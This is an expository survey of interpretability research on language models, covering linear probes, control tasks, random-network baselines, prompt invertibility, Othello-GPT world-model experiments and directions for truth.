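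The parts can also mislead people who read them one at a time, even when each part looks easy to understand. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk, with vaccination as one of its inputs. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vulnerable people presumably get vaccinated more often, so without those inputs vaccination partly stands in for vulnerability. Someone who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

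### States and steps

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, similarly divide research on models' internals into semantic interpretation, which studies what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies what operations the model performs on those representations. Most of the evidence for readable embeddings is semantic, including the parallel word pairs and the trees of cities and countries.

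Reading a model's states can still help explain its steps, however. The output step is fully known, so anyone who can read the last hidden vector can explain how the model turns it into word probabilities.

Earlier states also narrow down the possible steps. In the toy model, the vector at "bank" leaned towards water only after attention had run, so attention must have caused the shift. But the vectors for that one sentence don't show whether attention picked out "river" because of its meaning or because it came just before "bank". Both explanations fit "The river bank", but they predict different results for "The river has a bank".

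*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post on LessWrong, describes a related difficulty. Suppose a layer's vectors distinguish red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. A researcher could describe them with separate features for colour and shape, or with one feature for each of the four combinations. Looking only at that layer, the researcher can't tell which description matches what the rest of the model uses. The difference could matter when the model first processes a red triangle. Later layers that respond to "red" will treat the triangle as red, but layers that respond only to "red square" and "red circle" may not.

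In the discussion under the post, one reader replied that it would already be amazing to know which human concepts a model represents, even without knowing how it divides them up. Another said that a layer's vectors are a good place to start because they contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and said this was why their title uses "may be doomed" rather than "is doomed". They concluded that researchers very likely need information about the model's computations to choose the right description of its vectors.

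### Twenty readable features

Reading a model's embeddings can fall far short of explaining how the model uses them. Suppose a hidden vector encodes 20 yes-or-no features of an email, such as whether the sender is known and whether the message mentions money. A probe reads all 20 without error, and the later layers use only these features to decide whether the email is spam.

The later layers might compute a weighted sum. Each feature has a weight, and the model adds up the weights of the features that are present, plus a constant. If the total is above zero, it classifies the email as spam. The 21 numbers, 20 weights and the constant, would then explain every decision the model makes.

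Features can also interact. Mentioning money might be suspicious only when the sender is unknown, and the explanation then needs extra numbers for combinations of features. At the extreme, the rule is arbitrary, and the only way to describe it is to list the answer for each of the 2^20 possible emails:

| How the features determine the answer | Numbers in the explanation |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 21 |
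| Weighted sum, plus a weight for every pair | 211 |
| The same, plus a weight for every group of three | 1,351 |
| Arbitrary rule | 1,048,576 |

Most possible rules are of the last kind. The full table holds 1,048,576 yes-or-no answers, one bit each, so there are 2^1,048,576 ways to fill it in, a number with 315,653 digits. There are far fewer short descriptions than rules. In any given language, fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the table.

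The vector is equally readable in every row of the table. A person can name all 20 features and check them on new emails without making a mistake. So we cannot tell from a vector's readability whether the model as a whole has a short explanation.

Intervening on the features would reveal more. Changing "known sender" from no to yes always moves a weighted sum by the same amount, but under an arbitrary rule it reverses the decision for about half of all emails, and predicting which half requires the table. This is one reason steering results are stronger evidence than probing results. When Park and colleagues added a gender direction and "king" became "Queen", they learned something about the rule as well as the vector, at least near the output.

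A short rule can still have confusing parts. Suppose an email is spam whenever an odd number of the 20 features are present. Changing any one feature always reverses the decision, but whether the email becomes spam or stops being spam depends on the other 19. A researcher who studied the features one at a time would find no consistent connection between any of them and spam.

Explaining a single decision is not enough either. Lipton notes that a decision tree can be enormous while the path through it for any one case is short. Even the arbitrary rule can be written as a tree with 20 questions on each path and 1,048,576 endings. One could then explain why the model called an email spam by giving the answers to the 20 questions for that email. This explanation would be true and complete, but it would be useless for predicting what the model will do with the next email. An explanation should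 apply to new cases, which requires some regularity in the rule.

### What generalisation shows

The natural reply is that trained networks don't compute arbitrary rules. They couldn't learn one from examples, because a model trained on the answers for 10,000 emails would do no better than chance on the million or so other combinations. If a model gets 95 per cent of the unseen combinations right, both the task and the model's way of doing it must have some regular structure.

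This reply refutes the most extreme version of the argument. Language models regularly handle sentences that nobody has written before, so they cannot be lookup tables for whole texts. Sometimes the regularity can also be stated in a few words. "Divide, and wrap round after 97" describes most of what Saurez and colleagues' two-layer transformer does, regardless of how many weights it has.

But a rule can be regular and still be long. A rule with 100,000 numbers can generalise as well as one with 21 if the training data contain enough examples, and language models train on trillions of tokens. A rule can also be mostly regular. Suppose the weighted sum gives the model's decision for 99 per cent of possible emails and the other 1 per cent follow no pattern. At 32 bits each, the 21 numbers take up 672 bits. Listing the roughly 10,500 exceptions by their 20 features takes about 210,000 bits,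 more than 300 times as many. Someone who knew only the 21 numbers would predict the model's decisions well on average but be wrong about every exception.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think language models have this problem on a vast scale. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, and that a summary loses exactly those cases. This is serious for safety, because the decisions that aren't obvious are often the ones that go wrong.

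### How short a description could be

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give reasons to expect descriptions of trained networks to be long. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

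Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description and that some tasks don't have one, at least so far. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. No such rules are known for Go, though people have long tried to distil the game into instruction books. Any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's moves. Researchers have also tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but by 2019 they could not readily get below about 100,000 numbers. Lillicrap and Kording add that even the shrunken networks are not understandable in any meaningful sense.

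They attribute the complexity to the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that knows them has to store them one by one, along with the facts about tens of thousands of other kinds of object.

The balloon example is convincing about a model's knowledge but less convincing about the steps the model takes to use it. A telephone directory is also hard to compress, because no rule predicts people's numbers, but anyone who knows that it is in alphabetical order can look up a number and explain how they found it. If a language model stored its facts in an equally orderly way, a person could understand how it retrieves them without being able to hold them all in mind. In Lipton's terms, the model would be decomposable without being simulatable.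 Lillicrap and Kording's argument rules out a short description of everything a model knows, but the mechanism that uses this knowledge might still have one.

Their demanding test is that a good description of the mechanism should let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it. Nobody can build a chatbot from a list of readable directions, so embeddings fall well short of that standard.

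In the meantime, Lillicrap and Kording would settle for understanding how a network comes about through its architecture, its training objective and the learning rule that adjusts its weights. These fit into a few equations, and someone who knows them can build variants of the network and apply them to new problems. This resembles Lipton's algorithmic transparency, but he denied that deep learning had it, since nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. Knowing the architecture, objective and learning rule also doesn't explain particular answers, because all three can be identical in two models when only one was trained on text about balloons.

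Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility of understanding a trained network. They suggest that people might one day prove the task impossible, or that future AI systems might understand networks that humans cannot.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more definite. They compare an advanced model's terabytes of weights with a paragraph-long explanation of less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation existed, the model could probably be made orders of magnitude smaller. They underestimate how wasteful a network can be. A network of any size can learn to do division modulo 97 or add up 20 weights, so the size of the file sets a maximum for how complicated its function can be, but no minimum. Explanations can also be longer than a paragraph. Engineers, for example, understand aircraft with the help of manuals that nobody has memorised.

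Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more broadly that language models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole behaves in ways the parts do not. Meteorologists forecast the weather from higher-level patterns rather than by following every molecule, and psychologists usually explain behaviour from such patterns rather than neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do the same by studying patterns of activity across many neurons. They say such methods have already made models more honest and harder to attack.

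Their position is therefore closer to that of the defenders of readable embeddings than it first appears, because they too expect directions in the vector space to be useful for monitoring and controlling a model. But they do not think the model can be broken down into components that together explain its reasoning.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt even the comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be different and may carry traces of everything since birth. They argue that a summary of the brain could help predict something simple, such as eye movements, but could not perform the brain's complicated tasks. If they are right and the same holds for language models, high-level patterns might be enough to steer a model while leaving out most of what it does.

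### Measuring how regular a network is

Researchers currently give very different answers to the empirical question of how regular trained networks are. Cammarata takes an optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. In support, his colleagues at the company Goodfire report that neurons are sparse and predictable. In one of their results, as summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss, its average penalty for bad predictions, by only 2.9 per cent. If that is typical, a model's predictions on any one piece of text depend mostly on relatively few neurons. But those neurons can differ from text to text, so the complete list of steps may be very long.

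Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret because understanding has no agreed unit.

In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about very small networks, Hilton (2026) proposes a measurable test of whether someone understands a model's computation. Researchers normally estimate a model's loss by averaging over many examples. Someone who understood the computation should be able to deduce the loss from the weights without running any examples. Hilton's target is a deduction at least as accurate as the average researchers could get with the same amount of computing. A list of readable features would not be enough to meet this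 target, because the deduction must also account for what the network does with them.

The target can be surprisingly hard to reach even for networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for attempts to understand models completely. ARC thinks people will probably have to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy before they can fully understand one with billions. The difficulty of these small networks is strong evidence that complete understanding is a long way off. It is weaker evidence about partial understanding, because a researcher could know what most parts of a network do and still be unable to calculate its loss to within a fraction of a per cent.

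### Drexler's way round the problem

Eric Drexler accepts a strong version of the case for readable embeddings but still considers language models opaque. In *LLMs and Beyond*, he writes that they work in a space where concepts are directions, categories are clusters and reasoning transforms one set of vectors into another. He also says that a model's knowledge sits in "opaque, indivisible blocks" of billions of parameters, each meaningless alone. The two views are compatible because the vectors exist only while the model is processing a text, while the knowledge is stored in the permanent parameters that produce them.

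According to Drexler, this means that a model can't trace a statement to its source or reliably distinguish knowledge from guesswork, and people have no workable way to correct a false claim it has learned. In *Large Knowledge Models*, he proposes moving most of the knowledge out of the parameters. AI systems would convert documents into bundles of vectors and store them in an external database. A language model would search the database for vectors close in meaning to the question and feed them into its own layers. Many systems already look up passages of text in this way, but the model then has to work out their meaning again each time, without the surrounding context.

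Each bundle would be a separate object with a record of its sources, so people could add, delete or correct one without retraining anything. The language model could then be smaller, since it would need to store skills and common sense but not details like Drexler's example of the first 824 digits of pi. In the email example, he would move the list of exceptions into a file that anyone can inspect and leave the general rule in the model.

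In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler described an earlier version of the idea, in which vectors sit at the nodes of a graph, like words in a sentence diagram. A commenter there objected that restricting one part of a system to a form people can understand doesn't remove the mysterious computation. If the restricted system performs as well as before, that computation has probably moved into the unrestricted parts, and the better the learning algorithm, the harder this will be to prevent.

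Drexler replied that designers can influence where knowledge ends up. They can give each system the resources its task requires, and not many times more, and let it consult the shared store for the rest. He also acknowledged that systems would still need potentially opaque networks to act skilfully and converse fluently. His proposal would therefore make a model's facts easier to check but do much less to explain how the model reasons with them. The vectors in the store may not be fully readable either. In the worst plausible case, he wrote, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but most of its content would remain opaque.

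Recent work partly supports his description of the parameters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that models store facts in a spread-out but interpretable way, so the blocks may not be as indivisible as he thought. But the paper also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Correcting what a model knows by changing its weights is evidently still difficult, even when researchers can read some of the neurons involved.

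## Whether the model uses what can be read from its vectors

A model may not use the information that researchers can read from its hidden vectors, and unused information can't explain its answers. Similarly, police can identify a car's owner from its number plate, but the engine doesn't need the plate to run. Researchers read a vector by training a probe to predict some property from it, such as a city's latitude. A good prediction shows that the vector contains the latitude in some form, but not that any later layer uses it.

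### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run thousands of texts through a model, save one hidden vector for each, and pair it with the right answer. The model's own weights stay as they are. A linear probe predicts with a dot product, h · w, where h is the hidden vector and w is a list of weights. Ridge regression, a common way to choose the weights, minimises

Σ(y − h · w)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the right answer, the sum runs over all the training texts, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term penalises large weights, so that the probe relies less on chance patterns in the training texts. Researchers try several values of λ and keep the one whose probe predicts best on examples left out of the fit.

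Suppose three cities have vectors with a single entry each, −1, 0 and 1, and lie 30 degrees south of the average latitude, on it, and 30 degrees north of it. With λ = 0, the best weight is 30 and every prediction is exact. With λ = 1, the best weight is 20 and the predictions are −20, 0 and 20 degrees. The penalty worsens the fit for these three cities, but when vectors have thousands of entries, some penalty usually improves predictions for new cities.

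The usual score for numerical properties is R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances from the average. In the example with λ = 1, this is 1 − 200/1,800, or 0.89. Always guessing the average scores 0. For categories, such as noun and verb, the probe computes one dot product per category and picks the highest. Its score is the percentage it gets right. Either way, the score should come from texts that were not used to train the probe.

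### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge regression to look for a literal map of the world. They tested the three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller models from the Pythia family. They gave each model a name, such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra", and saved the hidden vector at its last token. The probe had to predict the latitude and longitude of places, the year in which historical figures died, and the dates of creative works and news headlines. The results for Llama 2 70B were:

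| | Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Ranking error | Ranking error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
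| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 neurons, barely improved on the linear one, which suggests that the information is encoded linearly. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the probe might partly create such a map itself. Suppose the model records only which country a place is in, with one direction for each country. A linear probe could then weight each direction by the latitude of that country's centre and produce a fairly accurate map, even though the model doesn't represent where the countries are. To test this, they left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the others, and checked where it put the missing one. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

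The last two columns of the table give the results. The ranking error is the share of names whose predictions land closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country more than doubled the error but kept it far below 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own, because features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference.

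None of this shows that the model uses the map. To test whether it does, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. In Llama 2 7B, they held one such neuron at a series of fixed values while the model completed a year beginning with "19" in a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written. Changing the neuron's value changed the predicted decade for all three works. When they switched the same neuron off, only two of the ten places in the test text where the model's loss rose most were years, and most were titles of albums and songs. The neuron evidently does more than supply dates, although knowing the period may well help to predict a title.

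### Probes that learn random labels

A probe is a small trained model, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's score could come from this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, on the standard task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They compared this with a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be a preposition. Knowledge of English doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can only learn it by identifying each word from its vector and memorising that word's label.

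Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real grammatical labels. But the large network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71 per cent of the random labels right.

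Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have seemed better at grammar only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can have learned random labels. The paper's method, which replaces the probe with a learned prompt, got 74 per cent of random labels right. That would make the method very unselective, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The assumption is too strong because each random label depends only on the word, so a vector that identifies the word already determines the label. Selectivity is therefore more useful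 as a warning about powerful probes than as an exact measure of what a vector encodes.

It remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same formula. But the control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden vectors from a model's written-out reasoning will correct the model's answer when inserted into a direct attempt. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect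 prediction scores 1.

### Findings in random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include probes, maps of which parts of an image influenced a decision, and techniques for finding circuits (connected components that carry out one computation).

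Sparse autoencoders rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, these dictionaries got similar interpretability scores whether or not the transformer had been trained.

The remedy in *Dead Salmons* is to run the same analysis on many random copies of a network and count how often they do as well as the trained one. The *p*-value, roughly the probability of such a good score if training had made no difference, is

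(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks it can go no lower than 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an early transformer from Google. Probes could tell from every layer whether a film review was positive or negative, far more accurately than by guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the random networks, probably because a random network still passes on which words the review contains, and words like "dreadful" indicate the answer. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, so the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is in the token embeddings and is still present after random layers.

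The researchers ran the same test on Pythia 160M, the smallest model Gurnee and Tegmark had used for their map. They kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything after them. A probe could read places' locations from the embeddings alone with an R² of about 0.45. After the last random layer, this had fallen to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although by the last few layers the difference was far too large to be chance. Much of this model's map therefore comes from the token embeddings, which presumably reflect which place names occur together in text. The result may not carry over to Llama 2 70B, which has more than 400 times as many parameters.

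*Dead Salmons* considers outperforming a random network a weak test. It asks researchers to test each finding against specific alternatives, such as a half-trained network or one with a single random block, and to say which ones they have ruled out. A probe's score measures whether a simple formula can recover a concept from the network's vectors, but researchers often report it as evidence that the network computes the concept.

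### If the vector keeps the whole prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden vector at their last token. The vector therefore determines the entire prompt, however long, which makes high probe scores even less surprising.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's weights. A transformer's operations are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights by hand that give the two prompts different last vectors. Training starts from random weights, which have probability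 zero of falling in the set where the distance is zero. Each training step stretches and bends the space of possible weights but doesn't flatten a region with volume into one without, so the probability remains zero.

The researchers compared the last vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two alike, which is consistent with the proof. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They wrote a program that recovers a prompt from the hidden vectors of one layer. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the program can try tokens one at a time until the vector matches. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 small, it got every token right and took 28 seconds on average. It needs the vectors at all positions, and nobody yet has an efficient way to recover a long prompt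 from the last vector alone.

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions this limitation, which matters for long prompts. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share one. But almost all of those prompts would be gibberish, and when Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models much more coarsely, they still found no two prompts with the same vector.

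If the vector preserves the prompt, some decoder can recover any property of the prompt. For example, it can find out whether the prompt contains an odd number of letters by reconstructing the text and counting. Hewitt and Liang warned in 2019 that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the vector still contains the information. But if a decoder can always succeed, its success is not evidence about the model. Suppose the prompt lists the moves of a chess game and the decoder contains a chess engine. The decoder will find the best next move whether or not the model can play chess.

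Only simple readouts are informative, because a more powerful decoder could reconstruct the prompt and reason about it. A linear probe can't do this, so if it succeeds on new examples, the vector must already hold the answer in a nearly finished form. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes placed cities that were not in their training data, so most of the geography must have come from the model. This is stronger evidence than invertibility alone, since a decoder with an atlas could turn a recovered city name into coordinates.

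### The Othello experiments

Researchers used the board game Othello as a cleaner test of whether a model uses what they can read from its vectors. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands. To work out which moves are legal, a player needs to know the colours of the discs on the board.

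In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "C5" and "D6" from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. The researchers then trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. That copy made illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

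Next they tried to read the board from the hidden vectors, using probes that label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, mislabelling at least 20 per cent of squares, compared with about 27 per cent on a random network. A probe with one hidden layer of neurons cut the error to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on the random network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the suspicion that the probe in this experiment, being nonlinear, might have computed the board itself. The poor score on the random network counts against this, since that network also passes on information about the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the doubt by finding that a linear probe works if it uses different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged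 to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Linear probes got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with no more than about 75 per cent when the discs were labelled black and white.

The labels matter because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe that reads *m* and *t* has the form *am* + *bt* + *c*, and it should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two black cases, it gives *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. For the two white cases, it gives *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, which also add up to 2*c*, so *c*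 must be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions. The vector did contain the colour, but in a form that suits a network playing both sides. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers can miss a simple code by looking for the concepts that seem natural to them.

A disc's colour often depends only on who placed it, so part of the board can be predicted without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that assumes discs never change colour. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the model tracks flips. On this stricter test, the evidence for an internal board was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

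### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board. They adjusted the hidden vector at the last move until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour, did the same in each later layer, and had the model predict the next move. They took as many of the model's most likely moves as the new board had legal moves, and counted every missing legal move and every illegal one as an error. Measured against the new board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

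This measure counts every wrong choice twice, because an illegal move always takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong choice in 17 boards. The edits worked even better on boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. This is especially strong evidence, because those positions could not have appeared in the model's training data.

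Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden vectors at every layer. The model then averaged 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without the edit. The success of this edit suggests that the model's later layers use information about the board along directions close to those the probe found.

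Both teams had to edit several layers because, after an edit in one layer, the next layer sometimes restored the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers write and read at the same time. One layer may be enough for reading the board, but controlling the model requires editing more than one, because later layers can recompute the board from the moves.

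*MetaOthello* (2026) tested models that had learned more than one set of rules. The directions that probes found for the board under ordinary rules were only moderately similar to those for a variant, yet edits with the ordinary directions controlled the variant's boards about as accurately as edits with the variant's own directions. So a successful edit doesn't prove that a probe has found the exact direction the model uses.

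The result extends to other language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the researchers knew the true board after every move and knew that it determines the legal moves. No one has such a complete description of the facts behind a conversation.

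### When the legal moves come before the board

The natural explanation of all this is that the model first works out the board and then picks legal moves from it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this two-step procedure as a finding of earlier research. If the model works this way, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves.

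Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the model's output step gave the right moves. In the first half of the game, the board mostly came first, as expected. From about move 30, however, the moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on. This still happened when they required only 90 per cent of the board to be right, or only the squares that make each move legal.

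Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may use a shortcut that needs only part of the board. But editing the model's internal representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way to find legal moves, or that it makes a quick guess in early layers and later corrects it using the board. Their edits show that the board influences the moves throughout the game, but not that the model always computes its moves from the board.

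### Directions for truth

Researchers have also looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Such a direction would be more useful than a map or a board, because it might show when a model's output contradicts its own information. It is also harder to find, since true statements have little in common apart from being true, and a probe can easily detect some other property instead.

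In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes to tell true from false in simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and the probes had good accuracy on statements about other subjects. By moving hidden vectors along a direction found by a probe, they could also make LLaMA-2 treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Probes trained in different ways had similar accuracy, but their directions differed in how strongly they affected the output. The difference between the average vectors for true and false statements worked better for interventions than the directions from standard classifiers. Probes with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how closely they match what the model uses.

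In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier methods of detecting truth and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, for example from plain statements to the same statements with "not" added.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one direction records whether the whole statement is true, and another records whether the claim without its "not" is true, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The two always agree on plain statements, so a probe trained only on those can rely on either or both. If it adds the first number to twice the second, "Paris is in France" scores 1 + 2 = 3, which is correctly positive. "Paris is not in Spain" is also true, but the claim without its "not" is false, so the statement scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the probe classifies it as false. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation of this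 kind in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate within a plane, where one direction works for both plain and negated statements and the other reverses with negation. They identified the first direction by training on both kinds of statement.

A direction that still separates true statements from false ones when they are negated could fail on another form of statement, and nobody can test every form. The experiments support the claim that models have directions that track truth over some range of statements and affect how the models judge those statements. There isn't yet support for a single direction that covers everything a model treats as true.

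A probe may not show when a model uses a truth value, even if the model clearly computes it. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)" to solve step by step. Throughout the written reasoning, they measured how cleanly the hidden vectors separated cases where a given step was true from cases where it was false. Their measure depends on how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups with a flat boundary, so it requires no probe. The separation peaked just before the model wrote down the result of a step, then fell, and rose again to a lower peak when a later step needed the result. Linear probes, by contrast, could read the result accurately long after the model had computed it. The timing suggests that the model prepares a value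 for use and then stores it in a less separable form. This evidence is indirect because the study observed the vectors without changing them.

### A ladder of evidence

These experiments support claims of four different strengths, each harder to establish than the one before:

| Claim about a property | Evidence it requires | Results that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| It is present in the vector | Some decoder can recover it | Any property of a prompt of moderate length |
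| It is selectively readable | A simple probe succeeds on new cases and beats suitable controls | Parts of speech in BERT's middle layers, places and dates in Llama 2 |
| The model uses it | Changing it changes the output as predicted | The Othello board, truth for simple statements |
| The model uses it in the way claimed | The steps between the property and the output also match the explanation | The Othello board in the first half of the game, in part |

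Some results only partly show that a model uses what can be read from its vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark could read a map from Llama 2 and found a time neuron that affects its output, but they intervened on single neurons that resemble the probe's direction, not on the direction itself. Sakata and colleagues could read an organism's parent in the tree of organisms from both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, but interventions worked more than half the time in Llama and seldom in Qwen3.

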